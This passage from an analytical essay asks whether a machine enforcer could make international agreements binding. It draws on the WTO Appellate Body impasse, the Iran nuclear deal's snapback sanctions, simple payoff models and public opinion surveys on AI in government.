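The United States refused that consent as terms expired, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals. A government that loses before a first-level panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* recorded the hundredth refusal in September 2026. On 24 November Colombia asked again on behalf of 132 members, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil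 requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

The United States officially complains that the judges went beyond the text, creating rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to. It cites 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not the complaint is justified, a machine would face it too if it had to interpret unclear clauses.

At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to examine additional American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States blocked this first request by objecting. WTO rules make a second request almost impossible to block, so the panel stage still has some compulsory force. Some members have also agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. This keeps a binding court for governments that want one, but the United States has not joined.

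A machine enforcer wouldn't retire, so nobody could disable it by refusing to appoint a successor. But it would need repairs, new chips and security updates. If every party had to approve these, any of them could disable the machine by withholding approval, as the United States disabled the Appellate Body by blocking appointments. If no approval were needed, whoever supplied the updates could change the machine's behaviour.

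### Sanctions that nobody could veto

The "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was the closest thing to an automatic penalty between great powers and a state they distrust. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. According to Just Security, the negotiators worried that a permanent member of the Security Council might veto new sanctions if Iran later cheated.

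They avoided this by reversing the question put to the vote. If a government in the deal believed that another was in "significant non-performance", it could notify the Council. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions off. If it did not, the old sanctions returned without another vote. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto", because any permanent member could restore the sanctions by blocking the resolution and none could veto their return.

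The United States was the first to seriously depart from the deal, withdrawing in 2018 and restoring its own sanctions. About a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. It eventually enriched uranium to 60% purity, compared with the 3.67% the deal allowed and the roughly 90% needed for weapons. The clause could restore sanctions only on Iran and had no equivalent penalty for Washington, so even impartial enforcement of its terms would have been lopsided.

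In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but most Council members dismissed the attempt because the United States had left the deal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany invoked the snapback by notifying the Council that Iran was in breach, citing a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit.

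Politics shaped the timing. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) notes that the three governments wanted to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency. They also could not have used the clause after 18 October, when the deal's UN provisions were due to expire. They had offered to extend that deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections, but it set no deadlines, and the Europeans went ahead.

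On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions off received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the UN's record of the meeting. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension later failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Russia, China and Iran denied that the sanctions had returned. Their joint letter to the UN (2025) called the Europeans' attempt to restore them "legally and procedurally flawed". They argued that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had lost the right to use the clause by breaking their promises of economic relief. In their view, the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification by a government in the deal. RUSI's *Snapback*,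 from a British defence think tank, agrees that the Europeans were within their rights. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had themselves used the argument about skipped steps against Iran when it reduced its compliance.

The veto had meanwhile returned at the enforcement stage. The Council committee overseeing the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can stop it from listing new companies or dealing with violations. The UN secretary-general proposed members for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026 eleven of the fifteen Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate, and Russia and China vetoed the extension (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). France suggested that Western governments might monitor the sanctions themselves, as they and others have done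 for North Korea since Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024. In October the United States called for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

A penalty that only some states impose may be too small to deter. Suppose a country gains 0.3 by breaking the deal and would lose 0.5 under full sanctions. If partners with half of its trade ignore the sanctions, it loses only 0.25 and is better off breaking the deal. In Iran's case, American sanctions were already in force, so the UN measures could add only part of the total penalty.

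The snapback did not bring back the inspectors either. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that they had not visited the bombed sites since June 2025. They could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA had put at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. By then a new war in Iran had lasted more than eight months. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Whatever Iran's motives, a state that has just been bombed has good reason to fear what inspectors might reveal, as Iraq did in the 1990s.

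As its drafters intended, the clause restored the sanctions in law over the objections of two permanent members. But only the legal step was automatic. People still had to decide that a breach was serious, find out where the uranium was, stop cargoes and freeze accounts. A machine could have replaced the accuser's belief with its own finding only if Iran had let it inspect. To stop cargoes or freeze accounts, it would have needed states to give it control of their ports and banks.

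### What a machine would change

Some of these failures came from the people doing the enforcing, and others from states that would not let anyone enforce anything against them.

| What went wrong | Example | Would a machine avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer lost its nerve | The UN in Rwanda, 1994 | Yes, if nobody could recall it |
| The guarantor had interests of its own | American pressure on Ukraine to settle, if the reports are right | Partly, since its owners would still have interests |
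| The penalty applied to one side only | The Iran deal | Not unless the parties agreed on fairer rules |
| Judges were accused of making law | The Appellate Body | Only where the rules left nothing to interpret |
| A state never accepted compulsory judgment | Russia and China at the ICJ | No |
| A state narrowed or ended its consent | Canada and the United States at the ICJ | Only if the machine could hold a state that wanted to leave |
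| States withheld what enforcement needed | Access to Iran's nuclear sites, approval of the expert panel | Only if it already controlled those things |

Automatic enforcement addresses guarantors' lack of will to act, but it can also make governments less willing to sign. A government may sign a treaty partly because it expects to escape if obeying becomes too painful, and it could not expect that if a machine always enforced the terms.

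Suppose a settlement gives A and B 0.5 each, and there is a 30% chance that A will later be able to take another 0.4 from B by breaking it. If a human guarantor stops half of such breaches, the settlement is worth 0.56 to A and 0.44 to B on average. Under a perfect enforcer, it is worth 0.5 to each. If A can get 0.52 by staying out, it will sign under the human guarantor but not under the perfect enforcer. If B can get 0.46 by staying out, it will do the opposite.

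A and B could still agree on the perfect enforcer if A's share rose to 0.53, leaving B with 0.47. But B would then be giving up part of its share to compensate A for losing the chance to cheat, which B's public might find hard to accept. The strongest states would be giving up the most, so they could ask for the largest concessions.

### Public opinion

Some people are willing to let AI govern them. In 2021 IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among respondents, 51% of Europeans and 75% of those in China supported the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a great deal.

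The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults about narrower tasks in June 2025. About 70% thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, and 61% said the same about identifying suspects in a crime. Both tasks resemble inspection more than punishment, and "a small role" could mean little more than sorting files for a human investigator.

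Neither question was about enforcing a treaty. Someone who would let an AI look for benefit fraud, or even sit in parliament, might object to one that could shut down their country's data centres on a rival's complaint. Researchers could test the proposal more closely by telling people that the machine had ruled against their country and asking whether the government should obey. They could also vary who had built the machine and whether the rival had obeyed the last ruling against it.
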